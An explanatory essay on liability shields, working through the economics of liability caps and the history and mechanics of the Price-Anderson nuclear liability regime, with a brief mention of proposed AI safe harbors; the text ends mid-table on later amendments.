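# Liability shields for nuclear power and vaccines, and what they imply for AI safe harbors

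## How liability encourages care, and what a shield changes

A liability shield is any rule that reduces what an injured person can recover from a firm in court. The US Congress has passed many of them, usually for one industry at a time. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies pay after a reactor accident. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires people with vaccine injuries to go through a federal compensation program before they can sue a manufacturer. Before each law passed, firms had said they would leave the market or stay out of it unless their liability changed. Each law also came with safety duties, money for victims, or both. Legislators have since proposed a similar bargain for AI developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in return for taking on safety duties. To judge any of these bargains, we need to know how the threat of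 lawsuits affected firms' care before the shield, and what replaced that threat afterwards.

### The law of accidents

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate victims, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. Most tort law is state law, so a federal shield generally works by displacing state rules.

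Under negligence, a victim must prove that the firm owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The main example most people will meet is product liability, under which the seller of a defective product owes damages even if nobody can show that the seller was careless. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product is unreasonably dangerous because a safer design was available, so the claim concerns every unit sold rather than one bad batch. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, notes that design defect claims bring a form of negligence back into product liability, since the court must decide whether the firm could have used the safer design at reasonable cost. Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a defendant behaved especially badly.

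### The care model

Economists who study these rules look at the firm's position before any accident. Suppose it spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *D*. The total cost to society is then

*x + p(x)D*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays *D* to its victims, so its own expected cost is exactly this sum, and a firm that cares only about profit will still choose the level of care that is best for everyone. It keeps adding care until the last dollar of it prevents one dollar of expected harm.

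Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, works through a case in which an accident does harm of 100, read here as $100 million. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%. Moderate care costs $3 million and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs $6 million and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected harm comes to $15 million with no care, $13 million with moderate care and $14 million with high care, so moderate care is best. High care would prevent more accidents, but the extra $3 million would reduce expected harm by only $2 million.

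Without liability, the firm spends nothing on safety unless its customers can see the danger and will pay more for a safer product. Buyers know roughly how a hammer can hurt them, but Shavell observes that they know much less about drugs. People who merely live near a plant aren't its customers.

If the firm's liability is capped at *K*, its expected cost becomes *x* plus *p(x)* times the smaller of *D* and *K*. If there is no cap but the firm has assets of only *A*, the same formula applies with *A* in place of *K*, because nobody can collect more than the firm has. The table applies both formulas to Shavell's figures.

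| Firm's position | Most it can lose | Cost with no care | Cost with moderate care | Cost with high care | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, no cap | 100 | 15 | 13 | 14 | Moderate |
| Assets of 80, no cap | 80 | 12 | 11 | 12.4 | Moderate |
| Assets of 80, cap of 50 | 50 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 | None |
| Assets of 40, no cap | 40 | 6 | 7 | 9.2 | None |
| Assets of 40, cap of 50 | 40 | 6 | 7 | 9.2 | None |

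Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the risk of an accident by five percentage points, so it pays only when the firm stands to lose more than 60 in an accident. A firm with assets of 80 would therefore take care without a cap, but takes none if its liability is capped at 50. Accidents become 50% more likely, and the cost to society rises from 13 to 15. The same cap has no effect on a firm with assets of 40, because that firm would take no care even without it.

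Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it would owe more in damages than it can pay, so the threat of a larger award no longer affects its decisions. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses. The utility may invest too little in safety, and may also build a plant it would not have built if it expected to pay for all the damage. Shavell shows that when care can vary smoothly, a strictly liable firm takes none at very low levels of assets and then takes more as its assets grow. The sudden drop in the table therefore comes from allowing only three levels of care.

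Defenders of the nuclear cap have used this point, arguing that an operator with unlimited liability would go bankrupt after a very large accident. Legal Planet's *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011), a post on an environmental law blog, correctly calls that a poor reason to cap liability. A cap set above a firm's assets may do little damage to safety, because the firm would go bankrupt before paying that much. But this is no reason to want the cap, and it doesn't justify one set below what the firm could pay.

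Real accidents also vary in size, and a cap reduces liability only for the large ones. In another of Shavell's examples, a careless firm has a 10% chance of an accident, which does harm of 100 in 80% of cases and 500 in the other 20%, so expected harm is 18. If the law limits damages to 100, expected liability falls to 10, and the firm will turn down any precaution that costs between 10 and 18 even though it is worth having. The precautions a firm is most likely to skip are those that matter only in a catastrophe, such as an extra concrete shell around a reactor core. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (2000), in *Capping Environmental Liability*, add that once damage passes the cap, the operator pays nothing for further damage, which weakens the incentive to stop an accident from getting worse.

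The effect of a cap also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens, so care removes its liability instead of only reducing the chance of it. With Shavell's figures, moderate care then costs the firm 3, while no care costs it an expected 15% of whatever it can lose. The firm will take care as long as it has more than 20 at stake, against 60 under strict liability, so a cap of 50 would not stop it from taking care. But this depends on a court being able to tell afterwards how careful the firm was, which is hard when the question is whether a company should have done more safety research years earlier.

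Liability also encourages care only if victims sue. If only half of them do, a firm that pays ordinary damages pays for only half the harm it causes. Shavell proposes doubling the award in the cases that reach court, which is one of the economic arguments for damages above the actual loss. A shield that bars only punitive damages can remove that correction, even if the shield looks mild.

### Forms of shield

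For nuclear power, a liability cap is a legal limit on the total that firms must pay for one accident. Other shields change who pays or what a victim must prove. Congress has tried most of these, as the Congressional Research Service's catalog *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) shows.

Channeling directs all claims for an accident to one payer or one procedure, whoever caused the harm. For instance, someone injured by a federal employee who was acting on the job must generally claim against the government, not the employee. An indemnity is a promise by one party, here usually the government, to pay claims made against another. The victim may still sue the firm, but the party that made the promise pays. No-fault compensation goes to injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. The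 1986 vaccine act set up such a program. A safe harbor protects only those who meet stated conditions. In 2005, for example, Congress gave gun owners some protection from lawsuits if they secure their weapons with a storage or safety device.

A shield's effect on care depends on whether a firm still pays more when it is careless. A no-fault fund can compensate victims generously yet do nothing for safety if every firm pays the same into it regardless of its record. An indemnity can leave some incentive for care if the government can recover its money from a firm that behaved badly.

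### What can take liability's place

Regulation is the most direct substitute for liability. In Shavell's example, a rule requiring moderate care brings the risk back to 10%, regardless of the cap or the firm's assets, but the regulator has to know the figures in the table. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and liability is a weaker deterrent when firms escape suit or run out of money. A shield with safety duties attached relies less on the courts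 and more on the regulator, which is a good trade only where the regulator is competent. The economist Anthony Heyes, in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (2002), calls himself a skeptic about that competence. He also points out that a reactor operator loses its own plant and its reputation in a serious accident, and the liability cap does not limit those losses.

Insurers, who have to pay for accidents, can also encourage care by inspecting firms and charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can check what matters, such as whether a safety device is in place, the premium will reflect it and the utility will take the right amount of care. If the insurer can't tell how well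 the utility trains its operators, the policy weakens the incentive to train them, because without it the utility would at least have had its own $200 million at risk. Firms with few assets tend not to buy full cover voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne, so the law usually has to require it. *Outsourcing Regulation*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes the optimistic view that private insurers could outperform government at creating incentives for safety in various fields. That seems most likely where accidents are common enough for insurers to learn from claims, and less likely where the worst case has never happened.

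The remaining substitute is monitoring by other firms that share the bill. US law, for example, divides the cost of a large accident at any one nuclear plant among all reactor owners. Suppose ten firms like Shavell's split every bill equally. Each pays 10 when it has an accident, so taking care saves it 0.5 and costs it 3, and on its own it would take none. But the ten together save 5 for every 3 that one of them spends on care, so they have good reason to set up a common inspectorate. Whether the inspectorate works depends on its powers, since Shavell argues that making third parties liable reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the firm that might cause the harm.

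### What an exit threat can buy

An exit threat is a firm's statement that it will leave a market, or not enter it, unless the government reduces its liability. Giving in achieves something only if the firm would otherwise carry out the threat, the government wants the firm in the market, and no one else can supply the product.

A firm's claim that it needs a liability shield is weak evidence that it does, since it gains from the shield either way. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a vice-president of a Canadian utility who said in 1994 that the country's liability cap had been a prerequisite for building its nuclear station. That may well have been true, but an executive whose company would have built the station anyway would also have had reason to say it.

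Even if a firm would really leave without a shield, that doesn't show that the shield is worthwhile. Suppose Shavell's firm has ample assets and earns 12 before paying for care and accidents. Under full liability, those cost it at least 13, so it leaves, and unless other people gain more than 1 from its presence, they are better off without it. Heyes made this objection in 2002, when Vice President Dick Cheney warned that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Price-Anderson Act. Heyes accepted that Cheney might be right, but said that supporters still had to show that the activity was worth having and explain why the market failed to reward it. In a working paper on limited liability, Hou (2023) finds that a limit on damages raises output but lowers care, and that it does better than full liability when the activity is worth a great deal to outsiders. In Hou's model, liability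 has less effect on output as competition grows, so the case for a limit weakens.

The size of the concession matters too. A cap of 50 keeps the firm in business, but the firm stops spending on care. With a cap of 80, the firm stays in business at a cost of 11 and still takes moderate care. Any cap between 60 and 90 would achieve both, so a legislature that grants the lowest cap the industry asks for may give up safety it could have kept.

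Some shields go to firms that would have stayed in the market anyway. In return, the government gets their consent to testing, inspection or disclosure that they would otherwise have resisted. For example, if the firm with assets of 40, which takes no care, would stay regardless, it will still accept complete immunity on condition that it takes moderate care, because its expected cost drops from 6 to 3. Society gains 2, but without a compensation fund the victims do slightly worse. Their expected harm falls from 15 to 10, but they used to recover 6 of it on average and now recover nothing, so their uncovered losses rise from 9 to 10. If the government had ordered moderate care and left liability unchanged, society would have gained the same 2 and the victims' uncovered losses would have fallen to 6. If the firm had ample assets and was already taking moderate care, the immunity would not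 improve safety.

The case for a shield meant to keep firms in a market depends on evidence about firms leaving, the insurance available and other possible suppliers. If the government offers a shield in exchange for firms' agreement to certain terms, the case depends on whether the firms did anything under the agreement that they weren't already doing, and whether the government could have required it without offering the shield.

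## The 1957 deal that brought private firms into nuclear power

Until 1954 the US government owned every US reactor and covered accident losses itself. It hired companies to run its nuclear plants and often agreed to pay any claims against those companies. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) traces these indemnities to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, whose contractors could not buy ordinary insurance against nuclear risks. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but it gave them no indemnity and required them to hold the government harmless for damage caused by nuclear material they leased from the government.

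Francis McCune, general manager of General Electric's atomic products division, had warned Congress about the problem while it was still working on the 1954 act. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the members of both houses who oversaw the AEC, that damage from a major accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1985). He wanted firms to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and the government to cover losses above that. Congress left the matter alone that year because it had no data on insurance and no private reactor would be running for some time.

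### The insurance gap

In 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They reported in June that a reactor accident, though unlikely, could be worse than anything known in industry, and that they worried most about harm to people and property outside the plant. That October they thought insurers could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. By May 1956 insurers had organized three pools, in which many companies each took a small share of the risk, and raised the offer to between $60 million and $65 million per plant. No other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million. As a condition, the executives thought it "absolutely necessary" that the AEC keep its outside committee of reactor safety experts, or something like it, and license only reactors that met strict safety standards.

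Nobody knew how far the damage from a bad accident might exceed what the insurance pools could pay. The AEC's estimates of that damage rose quickly over ten months.

| Estimate | Size of reactor | Radioactive material released | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner Willard Libby, May 1956 | 100,000 kilowatts of heat | All | $50 million to $200 million |
| AEC letter to the Joint Committee, June 1956 | 200,000 kilowatts of electricity | All | $180 million to $900 million |
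| AEC study WASH-740, March 1957 | 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts of electricity | Half | $500,000 to about $7 billion |

Some of the increase came from considering bigger reactors. The AEC assumed that a plant needs four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity, so Libby's reactor was far smaller than the commercial plants that utilities were planning. But for a plant of similar size, the worst case in WASH-740 was still nearly eight times the one in the June letter.

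Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1956, asked the AEC for a thorough study, and researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory did the work for what became WASH-740. They considered three accidents at a hypothetical reactor about 30 miles from a major city. If the containment building held, they thought injuries unlikely, and the public would bear only the cost of evacuation and the lost use of some land. If gases, iodine and a little strontium got out, between 2 and 900 people might receive lethal doses. If half of all the fission products escaped, the toll could range from zero to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, depending largely on the weather.

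WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study of reactor accidents, reported expert estimates that put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Other experts refused to give a number, and the study warned that the estimates had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

### How the firms' positions hardened

At first the firms disagreed about how urgent the problem was. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, told the Joint Committee that his company would build a reactor without federal money and that the lack of insurance would not delay construction. The reactor would pose no risk for three or four years, and Searing expected insurers to have found a solution by then, though he thought smaller companies might be deterred. Later that year the AEC wrote to firms to ask what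 they wanted. General Electric wanted a law passed promptly, and the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison wanted the government to take on the risk above some large fixed sum. Consolidated Edison, Detroit Edison, Westinghouse and Yankee Atomic were willing to wait for more study.

In January 1956 a panel appointed by the Joint Committee and led by Robert McKinney, a newspaper publisher, concluded that a lack of insurance could not delay or stop any substantial private work for at least two to three years. The panel regarded a federal insurance program as a threat to private enterprise and a last resort. The AEC's staff also saw no need to hurry, but they told the commissioners that the decision would depend on whether the industry would go ahead without government cover, not on new technical information. Firms that wanted the cover therefore had an incentive to say they would not go ahead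 without it.

Two members of the Joint Committee, Melvin Price and Sterling Cole, introduced the first bills in early March. In mid-March the committee held a closed seminar with utilities, manufacturers and insurers. Searing now said Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even begin construction. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the utilities and manufacturers thought only complete indemnity would allow private development to move quickly.

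So the firms made their threats firmer just after Congress had shown it was willing to help. They may not have been bluffing, since they had also spent a year learning how bad an accident could be. But Searing's company risked very little by taking his new position, because it was still years away from loading fuel.

Congress failed to pass a liability bill in 1956, but companies kept working on their reactors. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told his colleagues that industry representatives had assured him the delay would not impede their reactor programs. He later told Republican leaders that companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass in 1957. Because firms expected a shield, their continued investment that year is weak evidence of what they would have done without one.

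The most specific threat came in March 1957, when McCune told the Joint Committee that General Electric would stop work on Dresden, the plant it was building for Commonwealth Edison, if Congress did not pass an indemnity law that session. The threat was credible partly because all of General Electric's civilian nuclear contracts had clauses that would halt work if the company could not get liability protection. Asked whether General Electric would leave the field altogether, McCune replied that without protection there would be no customers, so nobody would stay in it. Lapses in the law decades later would give better evidence about such threats, but in 1957 the committee had only the firms' statements and contracts.

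### The options Congress turned down

Cole's first bill would have limited the liability of a plant's owner and its contractors to twice the plant's original capital cost. If damages were higher, a court would have divided that sum among the victims. The government would have added no money, and the limit depended on the price of the plant, which does not depend on how many people live nearby. Some lawyers doubted that the bill was constitutional. In May 1956 Cole abandoned it and introduced a bill that the AEC had drafted.

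The AEC wanted to indemnify firms without limit, above whatever private insurance they could buy. Its staff argued that there was no sound basis for choosing a ceiling, and that any ceiling might leave victims undercompensated. Their plan would have compensated the public in full but left taxpayers with an open-ended risk. It would also have protected firms completely, giving them no more financial reason to prevent a catastrophe than a cap would.

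The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed proposed legislation, preferred reinsurance. Private insurers would have sold the extra cover, and the government would have insured them. The AEC reluctantly added this to its bill as an alternative. Insurers objected that they had done their part by offering $60 million of cover, and the Joint Committee dropped the idea.

The most radical alternative was for the government to build the reactors itself. Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, both Democrats on the Joint Committee, proposed that the AEC build and run six different prototypes. They feared that private companies were moving too slowly and that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The Eisenhower administration wanted private industry to lead. The Senate passed their bill by 49 votes to 40 in July 1956, but the House sent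 it back to committee by 203 to 191, with Democrats from coal states joining the Republicans. Democratic leaders, who saw this bill and the indemnity bill as parts of one program, then refused to bring the indemnity bill to a vote, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

The Gore-Holifield plan weakens the case for giving in to the firms' threat to leave, because it would have made the government an alternative supplier. In 1956 the government had more experience running reactors than any private firm. It would still have needed companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse as contractors, and they would probably have expected an indemnity, as they had in earlier government work. But a utility could not have stopped the program by refusing to build. The threat was effective partly because the administration had decided that private utilities should own the plants.

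### Where the $500 million came from

Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, settled on an indemnity of up to $500 million per accident, on top of private insurance. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested the figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson 1990) cites a 1983 interview in which Ramey gave Johnson a slightly different account. He called the figure a "cut it down the middle" compromise between the industry, which wanted unlimited indemnity, and members of Congress who wanted no program at all. The figure did not come from an estimate of the harm in either account.

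Anderson's own reason for capping the indemnity at $500 million was political. He doubted that Congress would sign what he called a blank check, and warned that an industry unhappy with $500 million might end up with nothing. Libby's figures in May 1956 also helped his case by making $500 million look like nearly complete cover. When Anderson pressed him, Libby could only reply that he was not sure his figures were the upper limit. The AEC's corrected estimates arrived in June, and the highest exceeded the indemnity and the private insurance combined. The committee kept the $500 million cap both then and after WASH-740.

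U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957), the text of the Price-Anderson Act, limited firms' total liability for one accident to $500 million plus the private insurance the AEC required them to carry. With $60 million of insurance, the limit was $560 million. Congress could have protected the budget by capping only the government's indemnity and leaving firms liable for the rest. In the worst case in WASH-740, $560 million would have paid about eight cents for each dollar of property damage, leaving nothing for the dead and injured. Anderson's committee expected Congress to consider voting more money after such an accident, but the act did not promise any.

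The cap changed little for small utilities, which would have run out of assets well before damages reached $560 million. The large manufacturers had more to lose, and the act protected them too, because its indemnity and cap covered anyone who might be liable for an accident. Johnson notes that the drafters meant to protect small suppliers with few assets, and that critics have complained ever since that General Electric and Westinghouse got the same protection. General Electric, itself a supplier, had first raised the problem and had made the sharpest threat.

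Firms paid a fee for the indemnity. The AEC had proposed charging only $100 to cover its paperwork, but the Bureau of the Budget objected that free cover would be a subsidy. The act set the fee at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, though the AEC could charge less for developmental plants. At the AEC's ratio of heat to electricity, a plant the size of Dresden would owe $24,000 a year for $500 million of cover, or $48 per million.

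The insurance pools charged power reactors at least $1,000 a year per million dollars of cover, even for the layers least likely to pay out, though they promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses stayed low. By that standard, the government was charging about a twentieth of the market price. But if the chance of a major release was only one in 100,000 a year, the most pessimistic figure the experts gave for WASH-740, a fair price would have been no more than $10 per million, and the government was overcharging. In 1957 nobody could tell whether the experts were too confident or the insurers were charging heavily for a risk they couldn't measure.

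### Holifield's dissent

Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose the act in both 1956 and 1957. He had been suspicious of the firms since 1955, when he mocked them for campaigning to take over atomic power and then "putting their big toe in the water" and finding it cold. In his 1956 dissent he argued that the bill would let private companies take undue risks with public safety. He thought the public should not have to live beside a reactor that hardheaded insurance companies would not fully cover. He wanted the first reactors on isolated government sites until engineers had more experience.

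In 1957 he added that the bill was a substantial subsidy, and that its supporters were hiding this by talking about protection for the public. He used the worst case in WASH-740 to argue that the government might face claims of several billion dollars. This argument was weaker because the act capped the government's commitment at $500 million, and victims would have borne most of the remaining loss.

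The House passed the bill by voice vote on July 1, 1957, after two hours of debate in which it struggled to keep enough members in the chamber. The Senate followed in August, and Eisenhower signed it on September 2. Holifield later changed his mind, and by 1965 he was chairing the Joint Committee and defending the act. Johnson writes that he was apparently persuaded that the industry had behaved responsibly.

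### The Fermi reactor and the new safety duties

The safety provisions of the 1957 act came out of a dispute over a single reactor. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, applied to build a plant on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit, to be named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It would be a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses, and would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Two months before the application, the government's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test.

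The AEC's outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the plan in June. They wrote in a letter that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC treated the letter as an internal document, but one commissioner, Thomas Murray, read its conclusions aloud at a budget hearing. The day before, Strauss had said at the same hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The AEC would not give the letter to Michigan's governor, and asked the Joint Committee to keep it confidential.

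In August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a permit, on the condition that the company solve the safety problems before operating the reactor. The decision was more defensible than it looked. The chairman of the safety committee told his colleagues privately that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it had committed to the experiments they wanted. Labor unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that such conditions are weak because once a company has spent millions on a plant, the momentum is on its side.

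Anderson was furious about the secrecy and had the Joint Committee's staff investigate the licensing process. The AEC tried to head off legislation by publishing its own safety summaries and giving notice before it issued permits. Anderson went ahead with a bill in March 1957, and the committee folded it into the indemnity bill. The combined act made three changes to licensing:

- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which the AEC had set up on its own authority, became a permanent body under the law, with up to 15 members.
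- The committee had to review every application for a power reactor or a test reactor, and the AEC had to publish its report, apart from classified material.
- The AEC had to hold a public hearing on each of those applications, after 30 days' notice, even if nobody asked for one.

### What regulation the shield bought

Licensing predated the 1957 deal. Under the 1954 act, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it, and the AEC was responsible for protecting public health and safety. Outside experts had advised the AEC on reactor hazards since 1947. Members of the public could request a hearing, but the AEC released so little information beforehand that in practice they could request one only after it had issued the permit.

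The 1957 act therefore made an existing system more open. This was useful because under the new rules the AEC could not have withheld the letter about the Fermi reactor. But none of the three changes required a company to build a safer plant. The AEC appointed the safety committee's members and did not have to follow their advice. Holifield proposed an amendment on the House floor that would have barred the AEC from licensing a reactor after an unfavorable report from the safety committee, but the House overwhelmingly rejected it.

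The firms gave up very little in these provisions. General Electric, the electrical manufacturers' association and spokesmen for the insurance pools all supported them. The AEC opposed them because it expected delays, extra work and less candid advice. Its general manager listed these objections but recommended accepting the provisions to avoid a fight over a bill the agency badly wanted. The shield therefore helped to get some regulation passed, but the regulator made the concession, not the industry. Congress could have passed the same rules without a cap on liability, and probably would have, since it readily followed the Joint Committee on most atomic matters. The committee did not always win, however; the Gore-Holifield plan, for example, was defeated.

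The act's main new requirement for the firms was that they carry insurance. For any plant that could produce at least 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, they had to buy as much coverage as private insurers would sell. This guaranteed victims some money and gave the insurers, who were already drawing up inspection procedures, a financial stake in each large plant.

Beyond that, safety depended on the AEC's judgment. Harold Price, who ran its licensing division, told Congress in 1956 that writing comprehensive standards would be fruitless until particular designs had proved themselves, so his staff assessed each reactor individually. The chairman of the safety committee said that the industry's good record could continue with careful design, operation and maintenance, and "a good deal of luck." The AEC also had to promote the industry it regulated. Anderson's staff had studied whether to separate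 the two roles, but Congress left them together in the 1957 act and did not split them until 1974.

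## How the nuclear liability cap and insurance pool work

The cap on liability to victims of an accident at a large reactor has grown from $560 million in 1957 to about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners and their insurers would pay all of it, because Congress has replaced the federal indemnity for large plants with a system in which every reactor owner helps pay for an accident at any plant.

### Who pays, and in what order

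The damaged plant's own insurance pays first. Each site with a reactor of at least 100 megawatts, which includes every commercial site now running, must carry $500 million of liability insurance, however many reactors it has. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or about $2,200 per million dollars of cover, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work. The pools charged at least $1,000 per million in 1957, but the cover is now far cheaper in real terms because prices overall have risen about elevenfold since then.

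The required amount is still the most that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so it rises as the pool grows. It rose from $450 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*. The insurers also have some power over safety, because the standard policy lets them inspect a plant at any time. If the operator doesn't fix a dangerous condition, they can suspend its cover by the end of the next business day after they notify the regulator.

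If damage exceeds $500 million, every owner of a large reactor owes a retrospective premium, an insurance payment due only after an accident. The owners split the excess equally per reactor, regardless of whose plant failed. The eCFR's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* limits what an owner can owe for one accident to $158,026,000 per reactor, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any calendar year. In July 2025 the system included 94 working reactors and one closed unit at San Onofre in California. Together, their owners could owe about $15 billion, which would take seven annual payments to collect. If claims and legal costs exceeded that, each owner would owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

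This arrangement depends on owners having the money years from now. Each owner must show the NRC annually that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit or enough cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a lien on all its property and eventually end its license. If the yearly limit leaves valid claims unpaid, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury, and later premiums repay the loan with interest. So the government still bears some risk of delay and default.

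Nobody liable for the accident owes anything beyond the $16.3 billion. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress "will thoroughly review" any accident whose damages exceed this cap and take whatever action it considers necessary for full and prompt compensation. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the shortfall and at least one plan for paying it. From then on, the court must approve any payments beyond 15% of the cap, so that early claimants don't use up the money. The law doesn't specify a source for the extra funds, but Congress may tax reactor owners. Congress could also decide to pay less than the full loss.

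Damage from a severe accident could exceed the liability limit by tens of billions of dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, counting a separate round of premiums for each reactor. Victims would depend on Congress for the rest, nearly half their losses.

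### How claims reach the pool

The Price-Anderson Act channels claims to one payer, the operator's insurance policy. The standard policy covers the operator and anyone else legally responsible for the nuclear damage, except the federal government, and the liability cap protects all of them. If a reactor fails because of a manufacturer's faulty valve, for example, victims may sue the manufacturer, but the operator's policy pays. As the American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act* explains, victims can therefore claim against the operator without suing several companies.

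This helps victims because working out which contractor caused a meltdown could take years. But only reactor owners owe retrospective premiums, so a manufacturer could cause billions of dollars of off-site damage and pay nothing unless its contract with the operator requires it to. Householders depend on this system because ordinary US property insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

Until 1966 the act provided money for victims but left them to prove their cases under whatever tort law applied. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) made it easier for victims to win compensation after a large accident, which it called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The regulator can require firms and their insurers to waive certain defenses to these claims in advance. They then can't argue that nobody was at fault or that the victim was careless. They also can't argue that a claim is too late if the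 victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. At first, victims also had to sue within ten years of the accident. Congress extended that limit to 20 years in 1975 and dropped it in 1988, which matters because cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear.

The waivers apply only if the NRC finds both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage off the site. The release qualifies if, for example, someone outside the plant faces a whole-body dose above 20 rem, roughly thirty times what an average American receives in a year. The damage qualifies if it totals $5 million, or if five people die or are hospitalized within 30 days. The dollar threshold dates from 1968, so inflation has made it much easier to meet.

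Victims must still prove that the accident caused their injuries and how much they lost. For someone with a common cancer, proving the cause may be harder than proving negligence. But the waivers make firms strictly liable in practice for large accidents, and a cap is more likely to make firms less careful under strict liability than under negligence.

The 1966 law also let defendants or the regulator move lawsuits over these large accidents into the federal court for the district where the accident happened. In 1988 Congress extended this to lawsuits over any nuclear accident, including lawsuits already under way. A single court can then divide a limited fund among claimants, which would be difficult if several state courts were making awards from it.

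The bar on punitive damages, also from 1988, protects only firms for which the United States must make indemnity payments. That covers Department of Energy contractors and small reactors with federal cover. The government no longer indemnifies owners of large reactors against damages, so the bar as worded would not normally protect them.

### A $5 billion accident

If a careless operator with one reactor caused $5 billion of off-site damage, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million. The other $4.5 billion would be divided among 95 reactors, at $47.4 million each. That is more than an owner can owe per reactor in one year, so the payments would be spread over two years.

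| Who pays | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance pool | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Owner of each reactor, including the damaged one | $24.7 million | $22.7 million | $47.4 million |
| All 95 reactors together | $2.35 billion | $2.15 billion | $4.5 billion |

The careless operator would pay $47.4 million, which is less than 1% of the damage and the same amount every other owner would pay per reactor. A careful company with ten reactors would owe $474 million for an accident it did not cause. Another $1 million in damage would raise the careless operator's share by only about $10,500. Taxpayers would lose nothing if every owner paid, but if valid claims passed $2.85 billion in the first year, the government might have to advance the difference.

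The operator would also lose its reactor. The NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning up.

No US accident has yet led to a retrospective premium, so collecting one from reactor owners is untested. The costliest accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. Collecting the premiums could be harder than expected, because an accident serious enough to trigger them might also lead regulators to shut similar reactors, cutting the owners' income when the premiums came due.

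### How the cost moved to the industry

The act's protection for new reactors has always had an expiry date, but reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress prepared for the NRC, notes that Congress reviewed and changed the law each time it was extended.

| Law | Most an owner could owe per reactor after an accident | Government's share for a large reactor | Covers new reactors until |
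|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Nothing | $500 million | 1967 |
| 1965 | Nothing | $500 million, less any private insurance above $60 million | 1977 |
| 1975 | $5 million | $435 million, shrinking to nothing | 1987 |
| 1988 | $63 million | Nothing | 2002 |
| 2005 | $95.8 million | Nothing | 2025 |
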